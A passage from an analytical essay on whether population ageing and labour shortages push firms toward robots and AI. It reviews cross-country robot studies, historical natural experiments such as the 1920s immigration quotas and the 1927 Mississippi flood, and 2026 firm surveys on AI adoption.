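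In MIT News, Acemoglu suggests that why firms automate affects how workers fare. In Germany, robots largely made up for a lack of workers, whereas in the United States they more often displaced people who were still working. He says this may be why the labour markets of Germany, Japan and South Korea have done better. If he is right, this supports the idea that automation provokes less opposition when it fills empty posts, but the study did not measure opposition.

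### Why ageing did not increase imports of computers

Ageing did not predict imports of computers, manual machine tools or manual welding machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo see this as support for their theory, because a manual tool still needs a worker to use it. They also found no effect on imports of vending or laundry machines, which suggests that the robot result is not due to older customers wanting more automated services. The other kinds of patent they compared, including those for computers and software, did not increase with ageing either.

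AI runs on computers, but whether this result applies to it depends on why computers differed from industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that people often use computers to help with tasks they continue to do themselves. If that is the reason, ageing should hardly affect the spread of AI that helps workers, such as a letter-writing assistant, but should still speed the spread of AI that replaces them.

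Another possible reason is that computers went mostly into offices, while ageing mainly made factory workers scarce. In that case, ageing would not encourage firms to replace clerks with AI until retirements left offices short of staff too. Computers were also rapidly getting cheaper, as AI models are today, so higher wages may have made little difference to when firms adopted them.

The trade data can't separate these explanations because they record machines rather than how people use them. Two firms with identical computers may have automated very different amounts of clerical work. Acemoglu and Restrepo noted in their published version that there was little research on automating work outside production, even though AI had made more of it possible. A firm-level test from 2026 applies the birth-rate instrument to AI itself.

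### Older workers or fewer workers

Automation might respond to an older population or to a smaller one. In *Automation and population growth*, Abeliansky and Prettner (2023) studied 60 countries between 1993 and 2013 and found that robots spread faster where the population grew more slowly. A 1% increase in population growth went with a reduction of about 2% in the growth rate of robot density, the number of robots per worker. The result held when they changed the controls, the statistical method and the way they measured the number of robots.

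Acemoglu and Restrepo instead conclude that the age mix of the workforce matters and its size does not. Once they include their own measure of ageing, they find no link between population growth and robots, and no significant effect from the ratio of people over 65 to everyone younger. In their data, having fewer middle-aged people increases robot use about as much as having more older people does. The latter effect fits their model, in which the extra service work that older people do is useful only if production also rises.

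These results are hard to reconcile with data from so few countries, because a fall in births eventually makes the workforce both older and smaller. The two studies also cover nearly the same years and use similar data, so they don't independently confirm that demography matters. In a country whose workforce has already aged and is now mainly shrinking, the pressure to automate would continue if Abeliansky and Prettner are right, but would fade once the age mix settles if the other study is right.

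### Limits of the cross-country evidence

Sixty countries is a small sample, and a few of them have a large influence on the result. South Korea both aged fastest and added the most robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo reduce the influence of South Korea and other unusual countries, some estimates get smaller, but all remain statistically significant.

Several of the fastest-ageing countries are also major industrial exporters. Adjusting for the initial size of manufacturing and the initial number of robots lowers the main estimate from 0.73 to 0.59, so these differences account for some of the effect but not most of it. Comparing countries within the same industry also reduces the problem. But the adjustments use the size of manufacturing in 1990, and German and South Korean factories later gained many customers abroad. Rising export orders give a carmaker a reason to buy robots whether or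 not the population is ageing, and adjusting for conditions in 1990 can't fully remove that influence.

The robots in the data were also very different from modern AI. Most repeated programmed movements in a controlled space, and the counts stop in 2014. The data provide good evidence about welding and packing, but little about care homes or offices, and none about police forces or armies.

### Robot density today, and whether China fits

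The number of industrial robots worldwide grew to 5 million in 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The IFR compares countries by robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The 2025 densities below come from *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, the Spanish trade publication Interempresas' account of the IFR's November 2026 release. The 2024 densities come from the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. The ageing columns show the rise in the OECD's old-age to working-age ratio, in points.

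| Country | Robot density, 2024 | Robot density, 2025 | Rise in old-age ratio, 1994–2024 | Expected rise, 2024–2054 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | 20 | 55 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | 16 | 20 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | 32 | 25 |
| United States | 307 | 323 | 10 | 12 |
| China | 166 | 193 | 13 | 41 |

The world average robot density for 2025 is 152. South Korea, Germany and Japan are all well ahead of the United States, as they were in 2014. But the changes from year to year are unreliable. South Korea's apparent fall of 13% in one year more likely reflects revised data than scrapped robots. Part of Germany's increase may come from job losses, since density rises when a factory lays people off and keeps its machines.

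The effect of ageing also seems too small to explain today's gaps in robot use between countries. The published estimate is that a 10-point rise in ageing adds 16 robots per 10,000 industrial workers over two decades. South Korea now has 743 more robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers than the United States. The two measures count workers differently, and the effect of ageing may have grown since 2014, but most of this gap probably has other causes. The IFR points to South Korea's large electronics and car industries.

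China's rank in robots per factory worker depends heavily on the estimate of its factory workforce. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world for 2023. A year later, the IFR used updated employment data from China's statistics office, which implied far more factory workers, and China dropped to 22nd. It still had about 2 million robots, more than four times as many as Japan. It has since risen to 19th.

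China's growth is harder to dispute. Its robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 35% in the European Union and 24% in North America, according to Interempresas. In 2025 Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots, or 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers made 195,000 of them, nearly a third of all robots installed worldwide.

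This fits the idea that firms automate in anticipation of ageing, because most of China's ageing is still to come. But government policy is an obvious alternative explanation. Xinhua quotes the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributing China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, and IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes robots as central to the country's plan for 2026 to 2030. The IFR also expects labour shortages to keep increasing demand. The two explanations overlap if officials promote robots partly because they expect the workforce to shrink. Ageing would then drive automation through state plans as well as wages, and a country with the same age structure but a different government might automate much more slowly.

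## Natural experiments: what employers did when workers suddenly left

Ageing takes decades, and in that time machines improve, trade shifts and governments change their policies. This makes it hard to be sure that ageing led countries to buy robots, even with past birth rates as an instrumental variable. A sudden loss of workers for reasons unrelated to technology is better evidence of cause. Employers have no time to prepare, so whatever they do differently afterwards is probably a response to the loss. Similar places that keep their workers show roughly what would have happened without it.

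Economists call such an event a natural experiment. They usually compare the change in places that lost workers with the change in places that did not:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{lost workers}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{kept workers}}$$

In an invented example, the number of tractors per 100 farms rises from 10 to 30 where workers left and from 10 to 22 elsewhere. The loss of workers then accounts for 8 of the 20 extra tractors. The method assumes that both groups of places would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and researchers can check whether they did in earlier years. Because the method measures only the difference between places, it misses any rise in wages that a shortage causes across the whole country.

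The Bracero programme brought Mexicans to work temporarily on American farms. The US government ended it in 1964 to improve pay and conditions for farm workers at home, which shut out almost half a million people. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) compared states by how much the change affected them. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo's summary, farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise. Clemens and colleagues found no detectable benefit to the remaining farm workers. The data also did not fit their prediction of what would have happened if farms had been unable to change their technology or crops.

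### Farms, mines and factories in the 1920s

Farmers could already buy harvesters when the braceros left. The US immigration quotas of the 1920s are a better test of whether the availability of machines matters, because they cut the labour supply of several industries at once, and only some of those industries had machines that could replace the workers.

Close to a million immigrants a year had been arriving in the United States before the First World War. Congress limited arrivals from Europe to 360,000 a year in 1921, and the limit had fallen to 150,000 by 1929. The quotas were much stricter for Southern and Eastern Europe than for countries such as Germany and Ireland, and they did not apply to Canada or Mexico. Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, used these differences to measure how hard the quotas hit each of 460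 local areas:

$$\text{exposure of area } j = \sum_c \frac{\text{residents of } j \text{ born in } c}{\text{population of } j} \times q_c$$

Here q is the share of expected immigration from country c that the quotas blocked. It averages about 0.93 for Southern and Eastern Europe, 0.07 for Northern and Western Europe, and zero for the Americas. An area's exposure was about 9 percentage points if 10% of its residents came from Italy, but less than 1 point if the same share came from Germany. The study compares areas with similar numbers of immigrants from different countries, rather than simply comparing places that attracted immigrants with places that didn't.

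Each extra point of exposure reduced the foreign-born share of working-age men by about 1 point. Abramitzky and colleagues checked this by treating the border as if it had closed around 1900, when Congress passed a literacy test for immigrants that the president vetoed. The urban and mining areas that later lost immigrants were not already losing them then, and US-born workers were not yet moving in.

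Farmers who lost immigrant labour planted less hay and corn, which needed a lot of labour, and more wheat, which relied more on machinery. Their spending on hired labour fell by about 3.5% for each point of exposure. Petrol tractors had just become good enough to sell widely, but the evidence that these farmers bought more of them is indirect. The farm census did not count tractors until 1925, and the number of horses and mules did not change with exposure.

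Mines depended even more on immigrants, who made up 41% of miners in 1900. But miners still did most of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand, and no machine could yet do this work. Mining shrank in the states that the quotas hit hardest, and capital per miner fell too. This result is only suggestive because the data cover whole states, but the later history of mining supports it. Spending on supplies and machinery per production worker rose by 24% between 1919 and 1939, then by 800% between 1939 and 1954, once suitable machines were available.

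In theory, a shortage of workers gives someone a reason to invent a machine that can do their work. If the quotas had that effect in mining, it took about twenty years, although mass unemployment in the 1930s removed much of the pressure to invent one.

City factories could have mechanised, but they mostly hired other people. For each point of exposure to the quotas, urban areas received 1.5 fewer recent immigrants per 100 residents and gained 2.6 other newcomers. About a quarter of the other newcomers came from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean, and most of the rest from elsewhere in the United States. Across 246 cities, horsepower per factory worker did not rise with exposure. The economist Harry Jerome had visited several hundred plants by 1927 and could not say with certainty that the quotas had changed them much.

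The size of the inflow is less certain than its direction. A related study by Marco Tabellini found no such inflow into central cities. Abramitzky and colleagues, whose study areas include suburbs, suspect the results differ because many of the US-born newcomers settled there.

### Cotton planters after the Mississippi flood

Census data for the quotas show only changes within about a decade, but research on the Mississippi flood of 1927 covers a longer period. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) followed 163 cotton-growing counties in four southern states from 1900 to 1970. It compared flooded counties with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood.

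White planters in the region relied on Black labourers and sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. Planters kept wages low partly by making it hard for these workers to leave. When the levees broke, the Red Cross set up camps that held 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Local planters in effect controlled the camps. Guards forced people to work and beat those who tried to escape, which destroyed the remaining trust between workers and planters. Many families then moved to Chicago and other northern cities instead of returning to the plantations.

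Black residents of flooded counties were 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county during the 1920s than those elsewhere. By 1930 the Black share of the population in flooded counties had fallen by about 14% relative to other counties, and it stayed lower for decades. The total population hardly changed because white people moved in, but planters had lost cheap labour, and the higher cost of labour gave them a reason to mechanise.

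Farms in the flooded counties mechanised slowly. In 1930 the value of their machinery was about the same as in the comparison group. By 1940 it was 46% to 81% higher, depending on which other differences between counties Hornbeck and Naidu adjusted for. By 1970 it was two to three times as high. The later figures are less reliable because so much else changed in the South after 1940.

Tractors could already prepare the ground and plant cotton in the 1920s, and reduced the labour needed for planting and cultivation by about 30%. But southern farms did not pick much cotton by machine until the middle of the century. Planters who needed many workers for the harvest often hired families by the year, so those families were available in spring whether or not the farm had a tractor. Several historians argue that this made tractors less worthwhile. In 1940 flooded counties had only about 0.04 more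 tractors per farm than they would have had without the flood. By 1970, when machines could also pick the cotton, the difference was 0.62. AI could spread slowly for the same reason in jobs where it can do most of the work but the employer still has to keep someone for the rest.

The gap in mechanisation between flooded counties and others widened over time. If it had arisen because farmers replaced equipment destroyed by the flood with newer models, it should have opened straight away and narrowed as other counties replaced their own equipment. Farmers also began by replacing the mules and horses that had drowned. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at 243 counties in or near the valleys of other southern rivers that had no such flood. Those closest to the rivers did not lose Black residents or mechanise faster than those further away.

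Planters applied to the Red Cross to have their workers sent back, and one of the largest plantations, the Delta and Pine Land Company, set up its own refugee camp and used a special train to transfer its workers. Farmland prices did not jump after the flood, which suggests that landowners did not expect to profit from mechanising.

The same company experimented with tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War. Hornbeck and Naidu attribute the delay to public disapproval of the unemployment that tractors would have caused. This is only one company, but its experience fits the idea that replacing workers provokes less opposition when labour is scarce than when unemployment is high.

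### Immigration as an alternative to automation

If employers automate when immigrants stop coming, they should automate less when more immigrants arrive. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* (Lewis, 2005) tested this on American factories in the late 1980s and early 1990s. At the time, immigrants were much more likely than US-born workers to have left school without a diploma, and they settled in some cities far more than others.

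The data come from two government surveys, in 1988 and 1993. Each asked around 10,000 plants whether they used any of 17 technologies, such as robots and automated inspection. The plants made metal products, machinery, electronics, vehicles and instruments. Many of their less-skilled workers did assembly or welding, which these machines could take over.

Booming factories might both attract immigrants to a city and buy more machines, so simply comparing cities could mislead. Lewis therefore used an instrumental variable based on where immigrants from different parts of the world had settled in the past, because new arrivals tend to go where others from their country already live, whatever technology the local factories use.

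In a typical estimate, plants used about 0.5 fewer of the technologies, from a base of 6, when the relative number of less-skilled workers in their city was 10 percentage points higher. Between 1988 and 1993, plants in cities where this group grew faster also added less technology than forecast, and some stopped using machines they already had. By the same reasoning, plants in cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants automated more. These cities did not suddenly lose workers, so this case is closer to slow ageing than the others are.

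The cities might have specialised in different products, some of which need less automation. Lewis cannot completely rule this out, but comparing plants within narrow industries made little difference to the result. In the published version, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (2011), Lewis also concludes that the machines replaced the least-skilled workers but complemented those with middling skills.

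An ageing country's immigration policy therefore affects how much its firms automate. A government that keeps out foreign care workers, for example, increases the pressure to develop and buy care robots, whether or not it intends to.

The effect depends on which skills immigrants bring. *Immigration and Production Technology* (Lewis 2012) notes that the United States was nearly alone among developed countries in the 1990s in having immigration that made its workforce less educated on average. Where immigrants are more educated than the existing workforce, they may help firms adopt technology that needs skilled staff. Immigrants also invent things, and Abramitzky and colleagues cite two studies which found that the 1920s quotas reduced scientific discovery and patenting in the United States.

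Replacement workers may also be harder to find in an ageing country than they were for factories in the 1920s, which drew many of their new workers from other parts of the United States. If every region is short of workers, moving people between regions doesn't reduce the overall shortage. The country then has to recruit from abroad, often in competition with other ageing countries.

### Pay and bargaining power after the departures

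The workers who stayed gained little. In the Bracero case, Clemens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect on the farm labour market from zero, so a small gain or loss is possible. In the areas that the quotas affected most, US-born men did not move into better-paid occupations than similar men elsewhere. An earlier draft, *The Effects of Immigration on the Economy* (2019), reported that their earnings fell.

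However, the evidence on pay after the quotas is incomplete because the census did not ask about income until 1940. Abramitzky and colleagues instead estimated income from each man's occupation, age and state, which misses pay rises for men who stayed in the same job. Separate factory figures show that average wages rose by about 1% for each percentage-point fall in the foreign-born share, but this result is only marginally significant, and the average includes immigrants' wages.

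There are no county wage data for the flood. By 1940 the value of crops per resident had risen about 45% more in flooded counties than elsewhere. This is consistent with higher labour costs but does not show how much of the extra money went to workers.

Lewis's model explains how a city can lose workers without wages rising. Plants can make the same product by a traditional method, which uses many less-skilled workers, or by a modern one, which relies more on skilled workers. If plants use both methods and compete freely, each method must cost exactly as much as the product sells for. With that price set at 1,

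$$c_T(w_L, w_H, r) = 1 \qquad c_M(w_L, w_H, r) = 1$$

The cost of each method depends on the wages of less-skilled and skilled workers and on the price of capital, which one city is too small to affect. Two equations determine the two wages, and neither includes the number of workers. So when less-skilled workers leave, more plants switch to the modern method and wages stay the same. Wages start to rise only when no plant still uses the traditional method.

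Real wages are probably not this rigid. In a less extreme model in Lewis's 2012 survey, machines replace less-skilled workers and make skilled ones more productive. With realistic numbers, a change in the mix of workers affects relative wages about 40% less than in the standard model, which ignores these effects. A firm's ability to change its methods therefore weakens the bargaining power that workers gain from scarcity, long before machines can do the whole job.

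Labour scarcity can also bring workers benefits other than pay. Anthropologists quoted by Hornbeck and Naidu studied the cotton South during a labour shortage and found that landlords competed for tenants partly through a reputation for using less violence. Some planters also opposed the Ku Klux Klan in order to keep their workers. Landowners' need for workers was therefore an implicit check on their behaviour, but a weak one. The same landowners used threats and forced labour to stop people leaving, and the law gave Black workers little protection.

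### From sudden departures to slow ageing

Ageing differs from these shocks in ways that could make its effect on automation larger or smaller. Farmers in the 1920s could buy only machines that already existed, whereas employers and inventors can see ageing coming decades ahead and have time to develop new ones. Ageing also affects a whole country, which makes it harder to hire replacements from the next region. Both differences suggest that ageing could lead to more automation than these cases imply. But a slow change gives governments time to raise the retirement age or admit more immigrants, and gives firms time to move work abroad.

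Those who left were also mostly young. After the quotas, men aged 15 to 39 accounted for close to 90% of the lost immigrants. Ageing also removes experienced workers, as they retire, and a machine that can pick cotton or weld a joint does not replace a supervisor's knowledge of how a plant runs. Most of the jobs were manual, on farms, in mines or in factories, so these cases are weak evidence about clerks, nurses or police officers. The contrast between farms and mines is probably the most useful guide to AI. It suggests that shortages will speed up substitution mainly in jobs that AI systems can already do, and that services may shrink where AI can't do the work.

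People who leave a county take their spending with them, but cotton and wheat growers still had customers because they sold to distant buyers. People who retire stay where they are and need more health care and other services. The labour shortage can therefore get worse even if the workforce stops shrinking, and it is concentrated in work that is hard to automate.

Retired people also keep the vote, whereas the workers who left in these cases had little formal political power. The braceros were temporary foreign workers, and most southern states had effectively taken the vote from Black citizens by 1900. No large group of voters depended on these workers for daily care either. These cases therefore can't show whether an ageing electorate would accept machines in more roles or resist them. Larger losses of people, such as Swedish emigration and the Black Death, offer more evidence about politics,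 but they didn't leave behind an older electorate.

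## Surveys of firms: do ageing and shortages raise the use of AI?

Robots, tractors and harvesters are a poor guide to how offices and shops will use AI. Three studies from the summer of 2026 use surveys of firms about AI itself. One finds more AI adoption in countries with older populations, and another finds more among German firms that had trouble filling vacancies. The third finds slightly less in European industries where many workers are over 50. These results do not necessarily conflict, because each study measures a different aspect of ageing or labour shortage.

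The studies also count AI use differently. The study of countries counts only firms that described AI or automation as a recent improvement, which is fewer than 2% of them. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms about a list of AI technologies, and by that measure 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, according to *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms used some AI. More than 90% of the firms using AI reported no material effect on employment or productivity so far, so a firm that uses AI has not necessarily replaced any workers.

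### Firms in countries with older populations

*Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses World Bank surveys of 89,380 private firms in 144 countries between 2022 and 2025. The surveys ask firms to describe recent improvements to how they work. Nguyen used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find which of 14,001 descriptions mentioned AI, automation or robots. One German firm, for example, reported that robots now did welding its staff used to do by hand. Nguyen also classified 50 descriptions personally and agreed with the model on 90%.

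The model identified 1,656 adopters, or 1.9% of all firms. Only 221 of them mentioned AI explicitly, so the main results are mostly about conventional automation. Nguyen estimated how the chance of adoption varies with the old-age dependency ratio:

$$\Pr(\text{firm adopts}) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta \times \text{old-age dependency ratio} + \text{controls})$$

The function Φ converts the sum in brackets into a probability. The controls include national income per person, internet use, firm size, sector, world region and the year of the survey. A 10-point rise in the ratio raises the chance of adoption by about 0.6 percentage points, from 1.9% to 2.5%.

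That increase is large in relative terms but small compared with the general spread of AI. The UN expects the worldwide ratio to rise by about 10 points between 2025 and 2050, so on this estimate ageing would add 0.6 points over 25 years. The share of EU firms using AI rose by 12 points in the two years to 2025, although Eurostat's broader definition makes the figures only loosely comparable.

For explicit AI, the same rise in the ratio raises adoption by about 0.1 percentage points from a base of roughly 0.25%. The proportional effect is at least as large as for automation in general, but it is significant only at the 10% level because there are so few adopters.

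A country's age structure might reflect recent migration or advances in health care that also accompany new technology. Nguyen therefore used an instrumental variable, the dependency ratio that each country's population in 2000 would have led one to expect by 2025:

$$\text{predicted ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{a \ge 40} N(a)\,S(a)}{\sum_{a < 40} N(a)\,S(a)}$$

Here N(a) is the number of people in the country who were aged a in 2000, and S(a) is the worldwide rate at which people of that age survived the next 25 years. Those who were 40 or older in 2000 are at least 65 in 2025. With this instrument, a 10-point rise in the ratio adds 0.9 points to adoption, compared with 0.7 in the equivalent calculation without it. (The paper's text gives figures a tenth of this size, but they do not match the coefficients in its tables.)

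The instrument accounts for recent migration and differences in life expectancy, but not for lasting differences between countries. Countries with many 40-year-olds in 2000 were mostly in Europe and East Asia, and had often industrialised early. Nguyen acknowledges that such long-run differences could affect adoption today, but argues that the result is unlikely to be too high because using the instrument makes it larger. However, a lasting national trait could inflate the estimates both with and without the instrument.

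### Where the effect of ageing is strongest

The result is least certain for the rich, ageing countries that matter most here. Among 27 advanced economies, the estimated effect is 0.7 points for a 10-point rise in the ratio, about the same as in middle-income countries, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 2.8. The margin is wide partly because nearly all advanced economies have old populations, which leaves little variation to compare. The study therefore doesn't establish whether ageing has an effect in rich countries.

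Large firms account for much of the overall effect. A 10-point rise in the ratio adds 1.6 points to adoption among firms with at least 100 employees, but only 0.3 among those with fewer than 20. When Nguyen weights the sample to represent each country's private firms, most of which are small, the effect is no longer statistically significant. Ageing may therefore have little influence on a typical firm but still affect many workers, because large firms employ so many people.

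The effect of ageing is clear in manufacturing but not in services. The paper describes this pattern as reversed for explicit AI, but the reversal is in how much each sector uses AI. Service firms are less likely than manufacturers to adopt automation in general and more likely to adopt explicit AI. This does not show that ageing increases the use of AI more in services.

Ageing also seems to encourage firms to sell AI and automation. Nguyen found 589 firms that had introduced such products, including a Georgian firm with a self-service checkout and a Hungarian one with an AI system that lets shops forecast demand with fewer staff. A 10-point rise in the ratio adds 0.2 points to the share of firms introducing these products, from a base of about 0.7%, and the effects are similar in manufacturing and services. Only 82 firms both sold such products and used the technology in their own work.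 A shop with no technical staff could therefore automate by buying another firm's product.

### Whether scarce labour explains the result

Some of Nguyen's evidence suggests that firms in older countries adopt because workers are scarce. Ageing has a larger effect on adoption in firms that spend more of their revenue on wages. Firms in older countries are also more likely to call a poorly educated workforce their biggest obstacle, though they may mean poor schooling rather than a shortage of workers.

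Nguyen finds no link between adoption and growth in the working-age population, which fits less well with a shortage of workers being the reason. A shortage should raise adoption where that population is shrinking or growing slowly, but the estimate points slightly the other way. The lack of a link agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding for robots that the age mix of the workforce matters and its size does not.

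The results for wages and productivity also raise doubts. A 10-point rise in the dependency ratio goes with roughly 40% higher pay and 44% higher output per worker, even after Nguyen adjusts for national income. Nguyen reads this as a sign that firms are replacing scarce labour with technology. But ageing is unlikely to cause differences this large, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found no clear effect on output per worker. More likely, firms in older countries differ in ways the controls miss, such as better management or more equipment, which could also explain some of their higher adoption.

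### German firms with unfilled posts

Comparing firms within one country avoids many of these problems, because the firms share the same laws, language and national age structure. In *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026) studied 2,973 German firms in manufacturing, utilities and business services to see whether those that struggled to hire in 2017 were more likely to start using AI soon afterwards. They left out firms that had adopted AI earlier, so that AI could not have caused the hiring problems.

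About 37% of the firms had a vacancy that they could not fill, filled late, or filled with someone who lacked the required skills. Of these firms, 4.2% then adopted AI, compared with 2.1% of the rest. The gap remains after adjusting for the firm's size, age, industry, research spending and share of graduates. The study measures the shortage on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{shortage} = \ln(U + 0.5) - \ln(0.5)$$

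U is the number of posts that the firm could not fill as planned. On this scale, going from zero to five unfilled posts counts almost four times as much as going from five to ten. An average-sized firm with no unfilled posts has a 2.4% chance of adopting AI. Five unfilled posts raise that chance by 2.2 percentage points, while five more employees raise it by only 0.2 points, so the result does not simply reflect large firms having more vacancies.

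The number of new AI users is very small, at 86. A few dozen firms therefore account for the difference between the two groups.

A firm with ambitious digital plans might both advertise more posts and adopt more AI. Carioli and colleagues tried to deal with this by using two instrumental variables for the shortage:

- the number of people who worked for bankrupt firms in the same district, because they are available for other employers to hire
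- the average number of vacancies in the same district and narrow industry, because these firms compete for the same workers

With these instruments, the estimated effect roughly doubles. The second instrument is open to question because knowledge of AI spreads quickly in districts where many software firms are hiring, through suppliers, customers and people who change jobs. Firms there might adopt AI sooner even if they had no trouble hiring. The two instruments give consistent results, but the same bias could affect both.

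### Which shortages matter

Shortages are linked to AI use mainly in firms that were looking for graduates, especially graduates in computing, mathematics, science and engineering. Among firms that weren't looking for graduates, unfilled posts did not increase adoption. Carioli and colleagues suggest that firms use AI to help less-qualified staff do work that would otherwise need a specialist. AI would then augment the existing staff, but also substitute for the specialist the firm couldn't find.

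However, a firm may advertise for data scientists because it already plans to build AI systems, in which case the vacancy did not cause the plan. Measuring vacancies a year or so earlier does not fully solve this, because firms often plan such projects well in advance.

The finding also limits what we can learn from the study about ageing, because retirement removes drivers and machine operators as well as engineers, and the study gives no evidence that German firms short of non-graduates turned to AI. The main data are from 2018, when AI was mostly image recognition and machine learning for specialised purposes, so this may have changed.

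Later rounds of the survey, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, cover AI use up to 2024, including the first years of chatbots. Firms that reported any shortage in 2017 were about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI at some point in these years. This also holds when firms that had adopted AI by 2019 are excluded. Whether a firm had a shortage at all mattered more than how many posts were affected.

These results show that the original finding holds beyond the 86 early adopters. But hiring problems in one year are unlikely to have directly caused firms to adopt AI up to seven years later. Either the shortages continued, as one would expect with an ageing population, or firms that struggle to hire tend to be growing, innovative firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

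### Industries with more older workers

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, find that AI adoption was highest in industries where more of the staff were aged 25 to 49, and lower where more were under 25 or over 50, though the effect is weak. They combined Eurostat's survey for 2021 to 2025 with workers' ages in 2019, for 24 industries in 15 EU countries. If ageing speeds adoption, one might instead expect the most AI in industries where many workers will soon retire.

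In the study, a larger share of workers over 50 is associated with fewer firms using at least three AI technologies, but this is significant only at the 10% level. There is no significant association with whether firms use AI at all. The result for workers under 25 is more consistent across these measures.

The negative link is strongest in industries such as construction, where AI can help with few tasks, and fades in industries such as information technology services, where it can help with many. One possible reason is that AI lets inexperienced staff do work that used to require practice. For workers over 50, however, the difference between industries weakens or disappears with other measures of an industry's exposure to digital technology.

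This study adjusts for all differences between countries, such as Germany having an older population than Denmark. It compares, for example, German construction with German telecommunications, relative to the same industries elsewhere. It therefore measures whether older staff slow AI adoption among firms in the same national labour market, but does not test whether a national shortage of workers encourages it.

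Older staff may not be the cause even there, because an industry that invests little in new technology may struggle to attract recruits and so have an older workforce. Cette and colleagues reduce this problem by using ages from before the recent surge in AI, but an industry can fall behind over decades.

Research on individuals is also mixed. Cette and colleagues cite a study that found Japanese firms with a chief executive under 50 were more likely to adopt AI. They also cite studies of a multinational company and of South Korean workplaces in which more experienced staff accepted AI more readily. Older people often have more experience and seniority, so the effect of age probably depends on whether AI makes a person's experience more or less valuable.

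### Shortage and staff age as opposing forces

One way to reconcile the studies is that a shortage of workers gives firms a reason to adopt AI, while older staff make it harder for them to do so. The total effect of ageing is then the sum of two parts:

$$\frac{dA}{dD} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial S}\,\frac{dS}{dD} + \frac{\partial A}{\partial E}\,\frac{dE}{dD}$$

A is adoption, D is the old-age dependency ratio, S is the shortage of workers and E is the share of staff over 50. Nguyen estimates the total on the left. Carioli and colleagues estimate how adoption responds to a shortage, ∂A/∂S, and Cette and colleagues estimate how it responds to older staff, ∂A/∂E. The total can be positive even if older staff reduce adoption, as long as shortages raise it by more.

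The studies fit this account but don't confirm it. None measures both hiring problems and staff age in the same firms. They also cover different technologies, from welding robots to text generators, so one cannot simply add their estimates together.

If older staff hold back technology because training is less worthwhile near retirement, they should mainly hold back tools that staff have to learn to use. Consistent with this, Nguyen's adopters mostly automated tasks, whereas Eurostat's list includes text and speech tools that staff often operate themselves. But Eurostat's list also includes robots, and Cette and colleagues do not report whether older staff slow some technologies more than others.

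The low adoption in industries with many workers under 25 is harder to explain, because young people have decades to benefit from learning a new tool. Leaving out restaurants and shops, which employ many young people and have had fewer uses for AI, hardly changes the result. The ability to adopt AI therefore doesn't simply decline with age, and may depend more on having enough people who know the firm's work well and expect to stay.

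The evidence that shortages encourage firms to use AI is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that older staff hold it back. If both are true, adoption could speed up when a large generation retires. While that generation is in its fifties and early sixties, firms have many older workers and not yet an acute shortage. Once it retires, the shortage gets worse and the remaining staff are younger. Germany and several other countries are now entering this wave of retirements, but no study has yet tested the prediction.

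### Why the firm's own capacity matters more

Pulito and colleagues linked surveys of Danish firms in 2023 and 2024 to government records of each firm's finances and employees, which allows a much closer look at staff age. About 31% of firms used at least one established AI technology, such as machine learning or image recognition. In 2024, about half used generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

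Pulito and colleagues find only "limited and unstable associations" between staff age and AI adoption once they adjust for education, firm size, industry and digital systems. Before these adjustments, workers in the oldest age group made up 19% of staff in firms that used established AI and 25% in other firms. The gap in education was much larger, with 47% of staff in the firms using AI holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 28% elsewhere.

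The strongest predictors were a firm's size and how far it had digitised its records. A firm one standard deviation above average on an index of digitisation was 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use established AI. A firm with 10% more employees was about half a percentage point more likely to use it. Firms that relied on cloud computing were also more likely to adopt AI. But the survey recorded digitisation and AI use at the same time, so some firms may have digitised their records in order to use AI.

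The other studies have similar findings. In Nguyen's data, large firms are 1.9 percentage points more likely than small ones to adopt AI or automation, three times the effect of a 10-point rise in the dependency ratio. Cette and colleagues find that adoption is much more strongly linked to computer training and expertise, and to investment in management, than to the age of staff. Firms increasingly mention a lack of people who know how to use AI as an obstacle.

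A shortage of workers therefore doesn't necessarily lead firms to use AI. A large insurer that cannot hire claims handlers has digital records and technical staff, so it can try to automate the work. A small builder with the same problem may turn down jobs instead. If firms also lack people to install and manage AI, ageing could even slow adoption. The Danish study did not measure vacancies, so it cannot show how often shortages have any of these effects.

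These surveys all cover private firms, so applying their results to armies, police forces and tax offices is only an inference. Those organisations are large and often have extensive records, which might make them similar to the firms that adopt AI most readily, but they face different laws, budgets and pressures.

### National AI use and old-age dependency

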